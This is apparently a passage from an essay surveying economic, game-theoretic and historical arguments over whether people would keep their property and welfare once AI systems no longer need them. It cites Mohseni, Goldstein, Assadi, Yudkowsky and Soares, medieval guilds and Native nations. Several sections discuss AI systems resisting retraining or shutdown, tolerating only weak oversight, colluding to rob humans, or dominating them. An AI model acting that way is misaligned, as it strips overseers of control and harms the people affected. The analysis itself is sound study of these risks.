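In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) reaches a more hopeful conclusion using a formal model of an economy where computing power can do any job. In the model, wages settle at the cost of the computing power needed to replace a worker, and labour's share of national income falls towards zero. But total wages never drop below their level before AI, because workers as a group could always move to a zone without AI and produce what they used to produce.

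Such a zone would be an excellent disagreement point for people, and in Mohseni's terms δ would be zero. But Restrepo assumes that labour and computing power are the only scarce resources, and says the logic fails if the zone has to compete with the AI economy for other resources, such as land. Restrepo thinks people as a group would still be better off, because AI may expand the supply of these resources and because people own them. That doesn't help a family that owns no land and rents its home from its provider.

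Mohseni replies to Smith that comparative advantage only shows that θ is below 1. People also need the value of their help, 1 − θ, to exceed x_h. When θ is 0.95 in the table, people have a comparative advantage and perhaps jobs, but they get at most half of what they need to live as they did before AI.

### How much an AI would have to care

Once θ is 1 and people can impose no losses, they stay as well off as before only if the AI cares about them. Mohseni measures this alignment by α, the weight the AI gives to people's welfare compared with its own goal. An AI with overwhelming bargaining power gives people resources until the next bit would add more weighted value to its own goal than to their welfare. With x_h at 0.1, it leaves people as well off as before only if α is above about 0.96 at a capability of 100 in the model's units, or above 0.996 at a capability of 1,000. The exact thresholds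 depend on arbitrary units, but if the AI's goals are insatiable, the threshold approaches 1 as capability grows, because each extra resource becomes ever more valuable to the AI relative to what people could do with it.

Growth could make this requirement easier to meet. If AI makes the resources that people hold a hundred times as productive, x_h is only 0.01. In the example above, if human productivity rises tenfold along with capability, the required α stays at 0.96 instead of rising to 0.996. Mohseni accepts that growth could mean supporting people takes only a small share of resources, and that the assumption of insatiable goals could therefore be false. But people will always need some land, food and energy, and an AI that doesn't care about them still loses a little by leaving them any. The household's provider has no reason to pay the missing $400, even though it could probably afford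 to easily.

In the comments on the 2024 essay, Barnett compared people who have lost their influence to today's hunter-gatherers, who rarely obstruct anyone else's plans and so give few people a motive to attack them. Barnett thinks people would fare better than wild animals, which often die when someone clears a forest, because people can negotiate, make agreements and perhaps enhance their own abilities. The comparison with hunter-gatherers offers limited comfort, because farmers and states took most of the land hunter-gatherers once lived on.

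Mohseni concedes that if an AI could get what it wanted without taking anything from people, δ would be zero and they would keep their earlier standard of living. They would be worse off only if the AI wanted resources they use, in which case it could harm them just by outbidding them. But being left alone would not be enough for the household, because a provider that lost interest in the family would stop paying for their allowance, rent and groceries. To return to their old life, the parents would need employers, a hospital and suppliers that could still operate without the provider.

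An AI whose goals can be satisfied would be less dangerous still. Mohseni reran the calculations assuming that resources don't become more valuable to AI as it grows more capable. When AI was highly independent with strong bargaining power, and people had a lot to lose, the median α required fell from 0.98 to 0.51. Mohseni also agrees with Barnett that an AI with limited goals has little reason to harm people who want only material comfort.

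The disagreement is about people who also want to be able to correct the AI. Correction threatens even limited goals, so the AI has to care about people to allow it. Suppose people value control as much as consumption, and the AI's goal would otherwise be fully achieved. If their control is certain to change what the AI does, α has to be at least about 0.67. If the chance of a correction is only one in ten, about 0.17 is enough. The AI therefore needs more goodwill to accept effective oversight than weak oversight. A satisfied AI might give the family a comfortable life but no way to appeal against its decisions.

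### Why promises between people and AI are hard to believe

People might use the leverage they have now to obtain a promise of future support. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* explains why such a promise would be hard to trust. It uses a standard model in which two sides can share resources peacefully or fight over them. War destroys some of the resources, so there is normally a division that both sides prefer to fighting. That division depends on who would win, and AI may become much stronger after the two sides have agreed.

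Suppose people and AI systems divide a pot each year, each has an even chance of winning a war today, and war would permanently destroy a fifth of the pot. Fighting is worth 40% of the pot a year to each side, so both would do better with a promise to split it equally for ten years. But if people's chance of winning falls to 10% after the first year, fighting will be worth only 8% a year to them from then on. The AI systems can then reopen the agreement and offer 8%, and people will have to take it. Even if people received the whole pot in the first year, they would expect only 1.72 years' worth of it over the decade, compared with four from fighting at once. They might therefore start a war that a credible promise could have prevented.

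Goldstein notes that rational parties may be able to adjust their bargains if power shifts gradually. Sudden shifts are more dangerous, and Goldstein expects AI to cause them, partly because AI systems will help build their successors. Some agreements would also shift power themselves. For instance, AI systems that accepted an off switch would be weaker in every later negotiation.

This analysis covers only AI systems about as powerful as humanity. Goldstein excludes much stronger ones because bargaining models aren't useful for conflicts as unequal as one between people and an anthill. The analysis therefore applies best to the years before people lose their leverage, which is when the household's provider made its written promise.

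Mohseni finds that a binding commitment would solve the problem, and that people are most likely to get a good one while they can still halt AI progress. A company can bind itself fairly well today, because a court can seize its assets if it breaks a contract. But an AI system would have to stay bound even after it could outthink whoever was supposed to enforce the agreement.

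## The argument over whether AI systems would punish each other for mistreating people

If AI systems stop needing people, and people can't harm them, a household has nothing to threaten its provider with, but another AI system might. Suppose the provider is a group of AI systems that no owner can overrule, and it buys its chips from a separate AI system. The chip maker could refuse to supply the provider if it cuts sick children's allowances. But the chip maker would lose a good customer, and the household couldn't compensate it. Unless the chip maker cares about people, it will refuse only if it has some other reason to.

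Some writers think AI systems would have a reason to punish one that robs people, because the robbery would alarm every other AI system that owns anything. Others think AI systems would find it no more alarming than people find a farmer collecting eggs.

### How strangers can punish a cheat

Two partners who expect to deal with each other for years have a reason to be honest, since each can stop cooperating if the other cheats. Kandori (1992), in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, found that people who constantly change partners can also be kept honest, because cheating one person can lead others to punish the cheat. The paper also found that even selfish people will punish cheats under the right conditions.

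In Kandori's most surprising case, people can sustain cooperation even though they know only their own experience. Wolitzky (2022) explains the mechanism in *Cooperation in Large Societies*, a survey of this research. Everyone cooperates until a partner cheats them, and from then on they cheat every partner they meet. Cheating spreads from partner to partner until it reaches the person who started it, so a patient person would rather not start. The number of people cheating nearly doubles each round at first, so in a population of a million, cooperation would be gone after about two dozen rounds.

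The household couldn't trigger this punishment, because a victim in this model passes it on by cheating someone else, and the household has no dealings in which its cheating would hurt an AI system.

Punishment of this kind is also fragile. Wolitzky and Takuo Sugaya studied populations in which each person has a small chance of being someone who always cheats. If such a population is anonymous and large enough, cooperation collapses however patient everyone is, because one more person cheating barely changes how much cheating there is. Cooperation also collapses when people recognise each other but rarely meet the same partner again. It can recover if partners tell each other how everyone else has behaved. A large population of AI systems would probably include some faulty or hostile ones, so it would need shared records of who did what, though AI systems could exchange these easily.

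Kandori's other main result relies on labels, such as a reputation, a membership or a licence, which the community updates by fixed rules. An eBay seller who cheats one buyer gets a bad rating and loses business from others. A cheat can escape a bad label by returning under a new name. One remedy is to give all newcomers poor terms until they build a record, so that changing names puts a cheat at a disadvantage.

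Kandori showed that, with suitable labels, a community can sustain any outcome that benefits all its members. This flexibility is a problem for the household because the theory doesn't determine what earns a bad label. AI systems could give one to anyone who breaks a promise, or only to those who break promises to other AI systems, and either rule could last. Theorems of this kind usually require only that each member gets more than the minimum the others could force on it, and that minimum is almost nothing for a household that depends on its provider for everything.

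Citizens face a similar difficulty with their governments. *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast, 1997) argues that officials respect citizens' rights when doing so is in their own interest, and that this requires citizens to coordinate in policing those rights. Differences among citizens make this coordination hard without some central body.

### Why AI systems might fear being next

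Guive Assadi argues in *The case for AI property rights*, an essay last edited in January 2026, that AI systems would have good reason to settle on a rule that protects people too. Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI labs.

In the essay, Assadi asks why the rest of America doesn't rob Alaska, which has roughly $1 trillion in wealth. The other 49 states could change the Constitution to allow it, and they would easily win a war. Assadi thinks the main reason is that everyone else would then wonder who would be next. People who expect to lose a restaurant or a factory stop looking after it, so there would soon be less to buy. Assadi points to the economic collapse that followed the Bolsheviks' confiscations after 1917.

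On this view, secure property is a focal point, meaning an arrangement that each party keeps to because it expects the others to do the same. The parties don't have to like each other, trade or be equally strong. People could live on rents and dividends after their labour became worthless, because any AI that robbed them would make other AI systems doubt the safety of their own property.

The argument works only if AI systems have property to lose. Assadi would give them the right to earn wages, own things and make contracts once they have reasonably stable goals. Even an AI that wanted only paperclips could then work, invest and buy them, and it would have to weigh that against the risks of a revolt.

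In the AXRP podcast interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, Daniel Filan's main objection to the argument was that people would be the only ones doing nothing useful, so AI systems could agree to rob the useless and leave each other alone. Assadi answered that every AI system has to expect newer models to replace it. By then it would have savings, so it wouldn't want a rule that lets others rob anyone who has stopped being useful.

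The most capable AI systems might never become obsolete. Assadi suggested that weaker ones could go on strike, or demand higher wages, if the strongest robbed people. Filan imagined the strongest doing 60% of the work and the weaker ones 40%. The strongest could then kill the weaker ones and run copies of themselves on the captured computers, whereas human conquerors can't fill captured land with copies of themselves. Assadi replied that computers are easier to wreck than land, so the weaker systems could threaten to destroy their own computers. Small models might always be best for some simple jobs, but then the strongest could just build more of them. Assadi and Filan agreed that nobody knows how hard it will be to wreck valuable computers.

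Assadi also expects property rights to encourage alignment, because if AIs earned their own wages, a company would build one only if that AI wanted to repay its training costs. Filan objected that a company able to train an AI to hand over its wages could probably train it to do whatever the company liked, and people would then hardly need property law to protect them. Assadi thinks the earliest systems will be fairly easy to align, but that values will drift as AI systems produce later generations, and that property rights would matter most after that drift.

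The argument depends on there being many AI systems of different abilities that coordinate imperfectly, gain power gradually and become used to human property law. A single AI that could do everything would not need anyone's trust. Assadi puts the chance that AI software will improve itself explosively, which could produce such an AI, at 5 to 10%. Assadi guesses that the risk of something like human extinction or enslavement is also 5 to 10% if AI systems get property rights, and perhaps twice that if they don't.

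Filan worried about a chain reaction in which one AI robs people and the rest then have less reason to hold back. If each of 200 AIs independently had, say, a 0.5% chance of robbing people, the chance that at least one would do it would be about 63%. Assadi found this "somewhat concerning", but thought AIs might police one another to protect the system they all relied on.

Even if Assadi is right, the argument applies mainly to people who own property. The people in Assadi's example hold land and shares, but the household owns little and relies on a promised allowance. That allowance would be safe only if AI systems saw a broken promise to a family as a threat to contracts in general. A cut from $1,000 to $600 is also much less alarming than the seizure of everything in Alaska, and Assadi accepts that partial seizures have sometimes made economic sense.

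### Shared law and continued trade

The economist Robin Hanson made a related argument in *Prefer Law to Values* (Overcoming Bias, 2009). He argues that someone choosing a foreign country to retire in would look for friends, low prices and safety from theft, and would pay little attention to how its residents answered a survey about their values. He thinks people should judge future robots the same way. Once robots are vastly more capable than people, people could still live comfortably on their savings if the robots "use the same law to keep the peace among themselves" as they use with people.

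But many societies have protected property among their full members and given outsiders much less protection. Hanson gives a good reason to want AI systems to live under the same laws as people, but little reason to expect that they will keep doing so. If Assadi is right, AI systems' fear of being mistreated next is a reason to expect it.

Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster, makes a similar case in the first post of a series called *Classical Liberal AGI*. Patel estimates that Americans who earn six figures hand over roughly 20% of their income to old people. Few would voluntarily give that much to a stranger, but they pay because becoming an outlaw or leaving the country would be worse. Patel expects AI systems to stay within human law for a similar reason: those that left would fall behind others that could lease factories and power from people. A reader raised the worry in *Gradual Disempowerment*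 about states that no longer need their citizens, and added that groups have rarely or never kept political power after losing all their economic power.

Salib and Goldstein, in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, also want AI systems to have rights to own property, make contracts and sue, but they rely on trade. (Goldstein also wrote the analysis of war between people and AI.) They argue that current law traps the two sides in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does best by attacking even though both would prefer peace. A company that owns an AI with slightly wrong goals will want to switch it off or retrain it, and the AI has reason to resist. A contract not to destroy each other wouldn't solve this, because a side that had been destroyed couldn't sue.

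People and AI systems could make small contracts. People might provide computing power in return for a cancer cure, for example. Each deal would leave both sides a little better off, and years of such deals could be worth more to either side than winning a war.

Salib and Goldstein's argument therefore doesn't require bystanders to punish anyone, but it does require people to have something to sell. They think comparative advantage may keep this true for longer than many people expect. But it wouldn't help the household, whose provider has no use for anything the family could offer. Assadi's argument, which doesn't assume that AI systems want human labour, was meant for this situation.

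Salib and Goldstein also argue that threatening an AI achieves very little if it owns nothing and already expects people to switch it off. Once it has wealth and contracts, a court or another AI system can threaten to take them away.

### The farmer and the hen

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reply to arguments like Assadi's in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their book on superintelligence, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They aren't convinced that there will be many comparable AI systems. One might get far ahead of the rest, or several might merge or build a single successor.

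Even if many AI systems share the world and respect one another's property, Yudkowsky and Soares see no reason why that respect would extend to people. If you saw a man take eggs from a hen in his barn, you wouldn't think he was a thief. In the same way, an AI could take people's property and still be a reliable partner to other AI systems.

They also find it hard to believe that AI systems would keep pretending that much slower and less intelligent creatures owned almost everything. They compare this to a city where mice legally own most of the property and make all the important decisions. Nobody could predict exactly how that would turn out, but the city's humans would surely end up with nearly all the power.

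Assadi thinks the comparison with animals fails because animals can't understand an offer. If ants could, people would pay them to clean the insides of pipes, an example Assadi takes from Katja Grace. People understand offers, and they would have shared a legal system with AI from the beginning. Assadi compares people to an ice cream seller on a beach. Amazon doesn't take the seller's ice cream, even though the seller may never understand how Amazon is organised.

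This isn't a very good test, because Amazon would gain almost nothing from the ice cream, and police and courts would protect the seller. The dispute is over whether AI systems would protect people in a similar way.

Filan noted that people kill pigs, which can't understand a contract but do in some sense understand not wanting to die. If the fear of setting a bad example were strong, people who expect AI to surpass them would have a reason to stop eating meat. Assadi replied that animals kill too, so there is no shared rule for people to break. Most people have also never thought about how future AI systems might judge them, while AI systems will know that more capable successors are coming.

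Filan's impression, though, is that most people who work on AI risk still eat meat. This suggests that expecting a stronger successor isn't enough to make people treat weaker creatures well, but the evidence is weak because one person's diet hardly affects how AI will behave. Assadi said the argument might be a reason to become vegetarian again.

Whether other AI systems would punish a theft depends largely on what they infer from it. If the provider cuts the family's allowance, it may be willing to rob only humans, in which case the chip maker has no reason to worry. But it may be willing to rob anyone who can't fight back, or anyone who is no longer useful, and the chip maker could one day be both. The neighbour in Che and colleagues' model faced the same kind of doubt, and the provider could exploit the chip maker's doubt in the same way, by making it obvious that it breaks promises only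 to humans.

Assadi doubts that AI systems would naturally draw the line between humans and AI. They could just as easily form coalitions with people or split into rival groups. Assadi thinks that denying rights to all AI systems would make that line much more prominent by giving them a common grievance.

### Could AI systems check each other's intentions?

The chip maker wouldn't have to guess if it could look inside the provider. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that AI systems may be able to inspect one another's minds, or redesign themselves to be easier to read. They might also supervise the building of a new AI that both sides trust to represent them. An AI could then prove that it would rob people but never another AI system. People couldn't take part in such deals, because they couldn't tell an honest design from a fraudulent one.

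Assadi expects AI systems to be better than people at coordinating, but not perfect. Neural networks are opaque even to themselves, so two AI systems could share all their trained parameters and still be unable to predict each other. If they built an AI to enforce an agreement, one side might hide a flaw in it, and a less capable side might be unable to inspect it properly. Rational parties can also fail to reach a deal because proving their strength would give away an advantage, or because they can't bind their future selves. AI systems would therefore have to judge each other partly by past behaviour, including behaviour towards people.

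In the interview, Filan pointed out that an AI's artificial neurons are much easier to examine than a person's brain, and that developers can keep a record of everything an AI learned from. Filan also thought it would be a strange coincidence if people had already discovered every major way of cooperating. Future AI systems might make an advance as large as the invention of language, and leave people behind as people with language left other animals behind.

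Assadi thought this was reasonable but not decisive. There may be no such leap, or it may not matter between parties who already share a legal system. If only some AI systems made the leap, the others would still have reason to fear being mistreated next. People might also be able to enhance themselves enough to make the leap too.

Opacity supports Assadi's argument only up to a point, because AI systems wouldn't need to understand each other completely. A test that reliably showed whether an AI would rob only people or also other AI systems would remove most of the fear the argument depends on. Tools people develop for inspecting AI systems could make such a test easier to build.

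### What it would take to deter an AI

A simple inequality, which doesn't come from any of these writers, helps to show where they disagree. An AI is deterred from robbing people if q × r × T is greater than g, where:

- g is what it gains by taking people's property or breaking a promise to them.
- q is the chance that other AI systems find out.
- r is the chance that those who find out feel threatened and stop dealing with it.
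- T is what its future dealings with them are worth.

If g is 10, q is 0.5 and T is 200, the AI expects to lose 100 × r, so it is deterred only if r is above 0.1. The table shows how this threshold changes.

| Situation | g | q | T | r must be above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 10 | 0.5 | 200 | 0.1 |
| Other AI systems always find out | 10 | 1 | 200 | 0.05 |
| The offender needs other AI systems less | 10 | 0.5 | 40 | 0.5 |
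| A much larger theft that everyone sees | 100 | 1 | 200 | 0.5 |
| The offender needs nobody | 10 | 0.5 | 0 | No value is enough |

If many AI systems trade with each other and share records, T is probably large compared with the gain from cheating a few families, and q may be high. Even a fairly small r would then protect people. But if r is zero, as it is for the farmer and the hen, detection and trade won't protect them at all. Assadi and his critics therefore disagree mostly about r. They also disagree about T, because Yudkowsky and Soares think a single AI may come to dominate and need nobody else.

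One reason r might be low is that punishment is expensive for the punisher. Suppose the chip maker earns 20 from selling to the provider and would lose 100 if the provider later cheated it. Cutting the provider off makes sense only if the chip maker thinks the chance of being cheated is above 0.2. It may also have a cheaper way to protect itself, such as demanding payment in advance. In the original example, if every AI system that found out merely offered 5% worse terms, the provider would expect to lose 5, only half of what it gained.

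On the other hand, a minority of AI systems that care about people could be enough to deter the provider. If they account for 15% of the provider's future dealings and always cut off an offender, the provider's expected loss is 15, more than the 10 it gains. This assumes that the provider can't replace their business and that other AI systems don't join in the theft. If the provider shares its gains with the chip maker, or if all the AI systems agree to rob people together, nobody is left to punish them.

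Human markets provide some indirect evidence about r. *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (2017) examined how share prices responded when British regulators penalised companies for breaking financial rules. The companies' reputational losses were nearly nine times as large as the fines, but only when the misconduct harmed customers or investors. In an earlier version of the study, Armour, Mayer and Polo (2011) found that a fine for harming third parties had, if anything, a slightly positive effect on share prices.

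Investors seem to have reacted only to misconduct that could drive away the people a company traded with. A family that buys nothing would look more like a third party than a customer to an AI chip maker. This supports Yudkowsky and Soares. However, investors in a bank don't expect to become as powerless as the people the bank harmed, whereas the AI systems in Assadi's argument do expect to become that powerless. Experiments on reputation among AI agents are a more direct test.

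### Paying AI systems to expose each other

The science fiction writer David Brin proposes in *Can dumb apes plan for future AI demigods?* (2023) that the most powerful AI systems should have separate identities and compete with one another. They would earn memory, processing power or other resources by exposing their rivals' faults, which would give them a reason to act that doesn't depend on fear. Those that grew more capable and behaved well could reproduce by splitting into smaller systems, which would keep the competition fair.

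Lasting identities would make it harder for an offender to return under a new name, and the rewards would increase q. If q rose from 0.5 to 0.9 in the original example, r would only have to exceed about 0.06. But an AI could report an offender without punishing it. For example, it could expose the household's provider, collect the reward and keep selling the provider chips.

AI systems might also be reluctant to report each other. Buyers on eBay sometimes had reason to keep quiet about a bad seller, because the seller could give them a bad rating in return. Wolitzky cites strong evidence of such retaliation in 2006 and 2007, and eBay switched to rating only sellers in 2008. AI systems that all monitor one another could also retaliate, or agree to say nothing. Brin accepts that some will cheat, but hopes that more intelligent AI systems will see the benefits of fair competition and find better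 ways to maintain it.

Somebody also has to reward AI systems for reporting providers that break promises to families. People can do this as long as they control the computers. Once AI systems control the computers, they will reward such reports only if they care about people or think a provider that cheats a family might cheat AI systems next.

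## Historical cases of weak groups protected by rivals, embargoes or property law

Stronger parties have often promised to treat weaker ones well, and some have kept their word. The most precise explanation historians and economists have given for this concerns medieval merchants, who had to take their goods into cities where the local ruler controlled the soldiers and the courts.

### Merchants who could close a port

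Around 1241 a Flemish merchant in Boston, England, accused an English trader of not repaying a loan. English merchants dragged the lender and five others out of their lodgings, beat them, and robbed the rest of the Flemings. Attacks like this drove trade away, so rulers who wanted tolls promised foreign merchants protection. But once the merchants had arrived, a ruler could save money by not protecting them, or take their goods.

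In 1994 Avner Greif, Paul Milgrom and Barry Weingast argued that merchant guilds solved this problem by organising embargoes. A later book chapter, *Securing Property Rights from the Grabbing Hand of the State*, sets out the model and the evidence.

Suppose 1,000 merchants visit a city each year and do a million silver coins' worth of trade. The city charges a toll of 10% and spends 6% on protection, so it keeps 40,000 coins. If x merchants do x × (2,000 − x) coins' worth of trade, trade peaks at 1,000 merchants, and one more or less makes almost no difference. If the city stops protecting one merchant, it saves 60 coins. The table shows what it loses, at an interest rate of 10%.

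| Who stays away afterwards | Trade left | City's yearly loss | Value of that loss today |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cheated merchant | 999,999 | 0.04 | 0.4 |
| That merchant and nine friends | 999,900 | 4 | 40 |
| All 1,000 merchants | 0 | 40,000 | 400,000 |

The city gains by cheating one merchant unless many others respond. The chapter proves this for any city that has reached its most profitable level of trade, as long as each merchant is small and only a limited number of others hear about the abuse. If a guild can call all the merchants away, the city behaves well, because even cheating all 1,000 of them would save it only 60,000 coins.

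However, merchants tend to break embargoes, because the fewer who trade with a city, the more each one is worth to it. If 900 merchants came back, cheating one of them would save the city only 66 coins and cost it about 80 in future income. The 900 could therefore trust the city's promises and ignore the embargo. The city could then cheat the other hundred, saving 6,000 coins and losing only about 4,000 in future income. To prevent this, a guild had to punish members who broke the embargo. Many guilds could do so because they controlled trade in their home towns and could bar members from it.

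The chapter's best evidence comes from Bruges, where German merchants and most of the other foreigners moved their trade to nearby Aardenburg in 1280 because the city kept violating their privileges. After two years Bruges agreed to new terms, which it then honored for the Italians and Spaniards but not for the Germans. The Germans' local office had no power over merchants in Germany, so it couldn't have sustained an embargo alone.

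The German towns learned to act together. In 1284, after Norwegians pillaged a German ship, the towns stopped exporting grain, flour, vegetables and beer to Norway and posted ships in the Danish straits to catch smugglers. According to a chronicler, famine forced the Norwegians to make amends. When Bremen refused to join, the other towns shut its merchants out of every German trading office abroad. From 1307 to 1309 the Germans boycotted Bruges without help from other foreigners, and this time the city respected the agreement that followed.

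Ending an embargo because of a ruler's promise could be dangerous. Genoa stopped trading with Tabriz, in Persia, after the ruler there confiscated Genoese goods in 1340. Four years later the ruler promised compensation and good treatment, and the Genoese returned. He failed to protect them, so robbers took their goods and killed many of them.

Dessí and Ogilvie, in *Social Capital and Collusion*, reject much of this theory. They point out that most guilds dealt in local trade and never needed a foreign ruler's promise. The large ports usually had at least half a dozen foreign guilds, which were rivals and seldom supported one another's embargoes. When Pisa's merchants boycotted Sicily in 1137, the Genoese and Venetians kept trading there. Merchants from Kampen and Nuremberg broke the Germans' 1358 embargo of Bruges, and Flemish rulers later rewarded them for it.

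Dessí and Ogilvie also think that merchants owed much of their safety to governments at home. For example, when the ruler of Ceuta seized Genoese goods in 1231, Genoa sent its fleet. Guilds caused some of the danger themselves by attacking their rivals, and they paid rulers for monopolies that harmed everyone outside the guild. *Coordination, Compensation and the Expansion of Trade* (von der Fehr and Harbord, 2011) makes the narrower criticism that guilds could sustain an embargo just by restricting their membership, without punishing members who broke it.

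Rulers stood to lose something whether ships or embargoes did more to protect the merchants. But the household's provider would save money if its ten million families refused its payments. An embargo might still work if the provider's suppliers joined it, though the provider, like Bruges, could turn to rival suppliers and offer the best terms to whoever broke the embargo.

The theory also explains why some powerful rulers helped foreign merchants to organise. Organised merchants could punish a city more easily, which made them more willing to visit it, so the ruler gained trade. An AI company that still needs customers' trust might support an independent users' association for the same reason. The association would be most useful if it could still impose a loss on the company after the company stopped needing customers.

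### Native nations between two empires

Merchants could take their goods to another port. The Native nations around the Great Lakes had a different kind of leverage, because France and Britain were competing for the territory they lived in.

*The middle ground* (White, 1991) describes how French colonists and mostly Algonquian-speaking peoples built a shared set of customs in this region, often by misunderstanding each other in useful ways. Under these customs, the French governor acted as a father who had to settle disputes, give presents and offer protection. White thinks this arrangement required a rough balance of power and mutual need. It lasted because Europeans wanted allies and trading partners, and "could neither dictate to Indians nor ignore them".

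Native leaders often played two rival empires off against each other, according to the Newberry Library's *Native Nations in an Age of Empire and Revolution, 1750-1783*. Adelman and Aron, in *From Borderlands to Borders*, find a similar pattern in the lower Missouri Valley and around the Rio Grande, where competition between Britain, France and Spain helped Native peoples deflect colonial plans.

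French Canada surrendered in 1760, and France formally gave it up in 1763 in a treaty that the European powers negotiated in Paris without any Native nations present. According to Farrell (1985), *'To Keep Them in Proper Subjection'*, the British commander, Jeffrey Amherst, saw that the French could no longer supply the western Native nations, and that "whatever power does that must have them in subjection". Amherst cut back the presents and restricted sales of arms and ammunition. The commandant at Detroit thought this so dangerous that he hid the restrictions from his own interpreters.

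Amherst regarded the presents as charity or bribes. *The Lenape Origins of an Independent America*, in the Journal of the American Revolution, explains that the Native nations saw them also as a kind of tribute that the British owed for permission to occupy Native land. The household and its provider could easily disagree in the same way. The parents would remember the allowance as part of a bargain, while the provider might see it as generosity that it could end at any time.

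In 1763 a broad alliance of Native nations attacked the posts that the British had recently occupied, in a war now named after the Ottawa leader Pontiac. The alliance took all the posts except Niagara, Detroit and Fort Pitt, as White recounts in the chapter *Pontiac and the restoration of the middle ground*. The British relieved those three forts but didn't crush the uprising. London recalled its commander, Amherst, and his replacement, Thomas Gage, handed out presents generously, according to the textbook *The American Promise*. A royal proclamation also barred colonists from settling west of the Appalachians, though officials did little to enforce it.

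The Native nations therefore kept some leverage after they lost French support, but they had to fight for what they had once gained from the rivalry between France and Britain. They suffered heavily in the fighting. Smallpox devastated their communities, and Amherst approved a plan to spread it with infected blankets. A stronger party that fears a weaker one may make concessions or try to destroy it.

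The American Revolution then left most of these nations facing a single power. White dates the middle ground's final collapse to when these nations could no longer force white people to take part in it. Deloria's *What Is the Middle Ground Anyway* similarly describes middle grounds breaking down into uneven dialogues when power shifts decisively to one side.

Historians disagree about how much the weaker side gained. In his preface to the 2011 edition, White discusses Havard, who sees overwhelming colonial power and thinks Europeans used mediation to secure their dominance. White also discusses James Merrell, who found no middle ground on the Pennsylvania frontier. Rivalry between empires evidently wasn't enough by itself to produce a middle ground.

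In Mohseni's model, rival AI systems bid for people's help, much as France and Britain bid for warriors and furs. Two AI providers would have a reason to compete for the household in this way only if winning it over made one of them stronger. Even then, they could settle their differences without consulting the people they had competed for, as France and Britain did in Paris.

### Alaska, the Cherokee removal and Tasmania

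Alaskans, Assadi's main example, have protections besides other Americans' fear of being robbed next. They elect two senators, can sue in federal court, and have relatives and business partners all over the country.

Alaska Natives had much weaker protection. In *Tee-Hit-Ton Indians v. United States* (1955), the Supreme Court decided that the federal government owed a Tlingit clan nothing for timber from land the clan claimed, because Congress had never recognised its title. Other American landowners had little reason to feel threatened, since their titles didn't depend on such recognition. In 1971 Congress settled Alaska Native claims by granting about 44 million acres and nearly $1 billion. By then the claimants had leverage, because their claims were helping to hold up a pipeline from the new oilfield at Prudhoe Bay.

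The Cherokees had a better legal position and still lost their land. Assadi thinks their removal was a mistake even from the United States' selfish point of view. President Thomas Jefferson wanted Native nations to take up modern farming, which needs less land than hunting, so that settlers could have the rest. Assadi says this was working with the Cherokees until Andrew Jackson abandoned it, partly out of racism and partly because the government couldn't keep settlers off Cherokee land. Other nations then had good reason not to trust American offers, which made later wars longer and more expensive.

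Even the restrained policy was harsh. In the AXRP interview, Assadi called it a "semi-coerced sale" and guessed that farming might need about a tenth of the original land. A comparable policy for the household would cut the medical allowance from $1,000 to $100 and offer the family some training in return.

The Cherokees had treaties, farms and a written constitution, and in *Worcester v. Georgia* (1832) the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force in their territory. Georgia gave their land to white settlers by lottery anyway. In 1838 federal troops forced most of the Cherokees to move west, and thousands died.

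Claudio Saunt's history of the removals, *Unworthy Republic*, stresses the profits that planters and northern investors hoped to make from new cotton land worked by enslaved people. Removal may therefore have been rational for those who profited, even if taxpayers paid for the later wars and soldiers had to fight them. Other Native nations had reason to fear being next, as Assadi's theory predicts, but they weren't strong enough to deter the United States. White landowners were, but those who won Cherokee land in the lottery benefited from the theft. This case is closer to what Yudkowsky and Soares expect of AI systems, which could respect one another's property while taking people's.

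Assadi said in the interview that the United States should have policed the settlers. Daniel Filan replied that it would have been hard for the United States to police Jackson, its own president. The household would face the same difficulty if the AI system with the most power to enforce its contract had also broken it.

Assadi finds Tasmania the closest case to the total expropriation people fear from AI. Rising seas cut the island off from mainland Australia about 12,000 years ago, and its small population gradually lost much of its technology. In the 19th century, British colonists killed many Aboriginal Tasmanians and exiled most of the survivors. Assadi says negotiation was impossible because the Tasmanians had no authorities to negotiate with.

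The historical record is less clear about Tasmania. Aboriginal fighters there killed about two hundred colonists, mostly in the late 1820s, and the colonial government sent George Augustus Robinson to persuade the remaining groups to stop fighting. Historian Henry Reynolds argues that they left their land under a negotiated agreement. In 1846 a group of exiles petitioned Queen Victoria, writing that they had not been taken prisoner but had freely given up their country after defending themselves. If Reynolds is right, the two sides could negotiate, but the exiles could not enforce the agreement. Tasmania still has an Aboriginal community today.

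Assadi is right that conquerors have rarely taken everything. Some Indian princes kept their lands throughout British rule, and the Aztec royal family joined the Spanish nobility. In another of Assadi's examples, the Mongols planned to kill the Chinese and turn their farms into pasture, until the adviser Yelü Chucai persuaded them to tax the farmers instead. But these conquerors held back largely because the people they conquered could grow food, pay taxes and help them govern. An AI provider that needed none of this would not have this reason for restraint.

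### Governments that live on oil

Oil gives a government an income that doesn't depend on most of its people's work. In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross compared data from 113 countries for 1971 to 1997 and found that those relying more on oil exports tended to be less democratic, even outside the Middle East. Ross found some support for three explanations. Oil money lets a government keep taxes low and spend generously, so people demand less of a say. It also pays for larger security forces. And an economy can grow rich on oil without the education and skilled jobs that help people organise.

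Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged this result in 2011. Oil-rich countries may be undemocratic for reasons older than their oil industries. The Gulf monarchies, for instance, weren't democracies before they exported oil. Haber and Menaldo therefore followed countries over time, some from as early as 1800. They found that relying more on oil and minerals didn't generally make a country less democratic, and was sometimes followed by more democracy. Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that the damage appears in the data only from about the late 1970s, after many governments had taken control of oil income from foreign companies.

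Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine apply the comparison to AI in *The Intelligence Curse*, a 2025 essay series. They argue, much as *Gradual Disempowerment* does, that governments and companies that earn their income from AI will have little reason to invest in people. Like Clark and colleagues, they point to Norway as evidence that strong institutions can prevent this.

The dispute over oil makes this argument less certain. If Haber and Menaldo are right, a government doesn't necessarily get worse when its income doesn't depend on citizens. But every oil state needs soldiers, doctors and civil servants. AI could replace all of them, so its effect might be much stronger than any effect of oil in these data.

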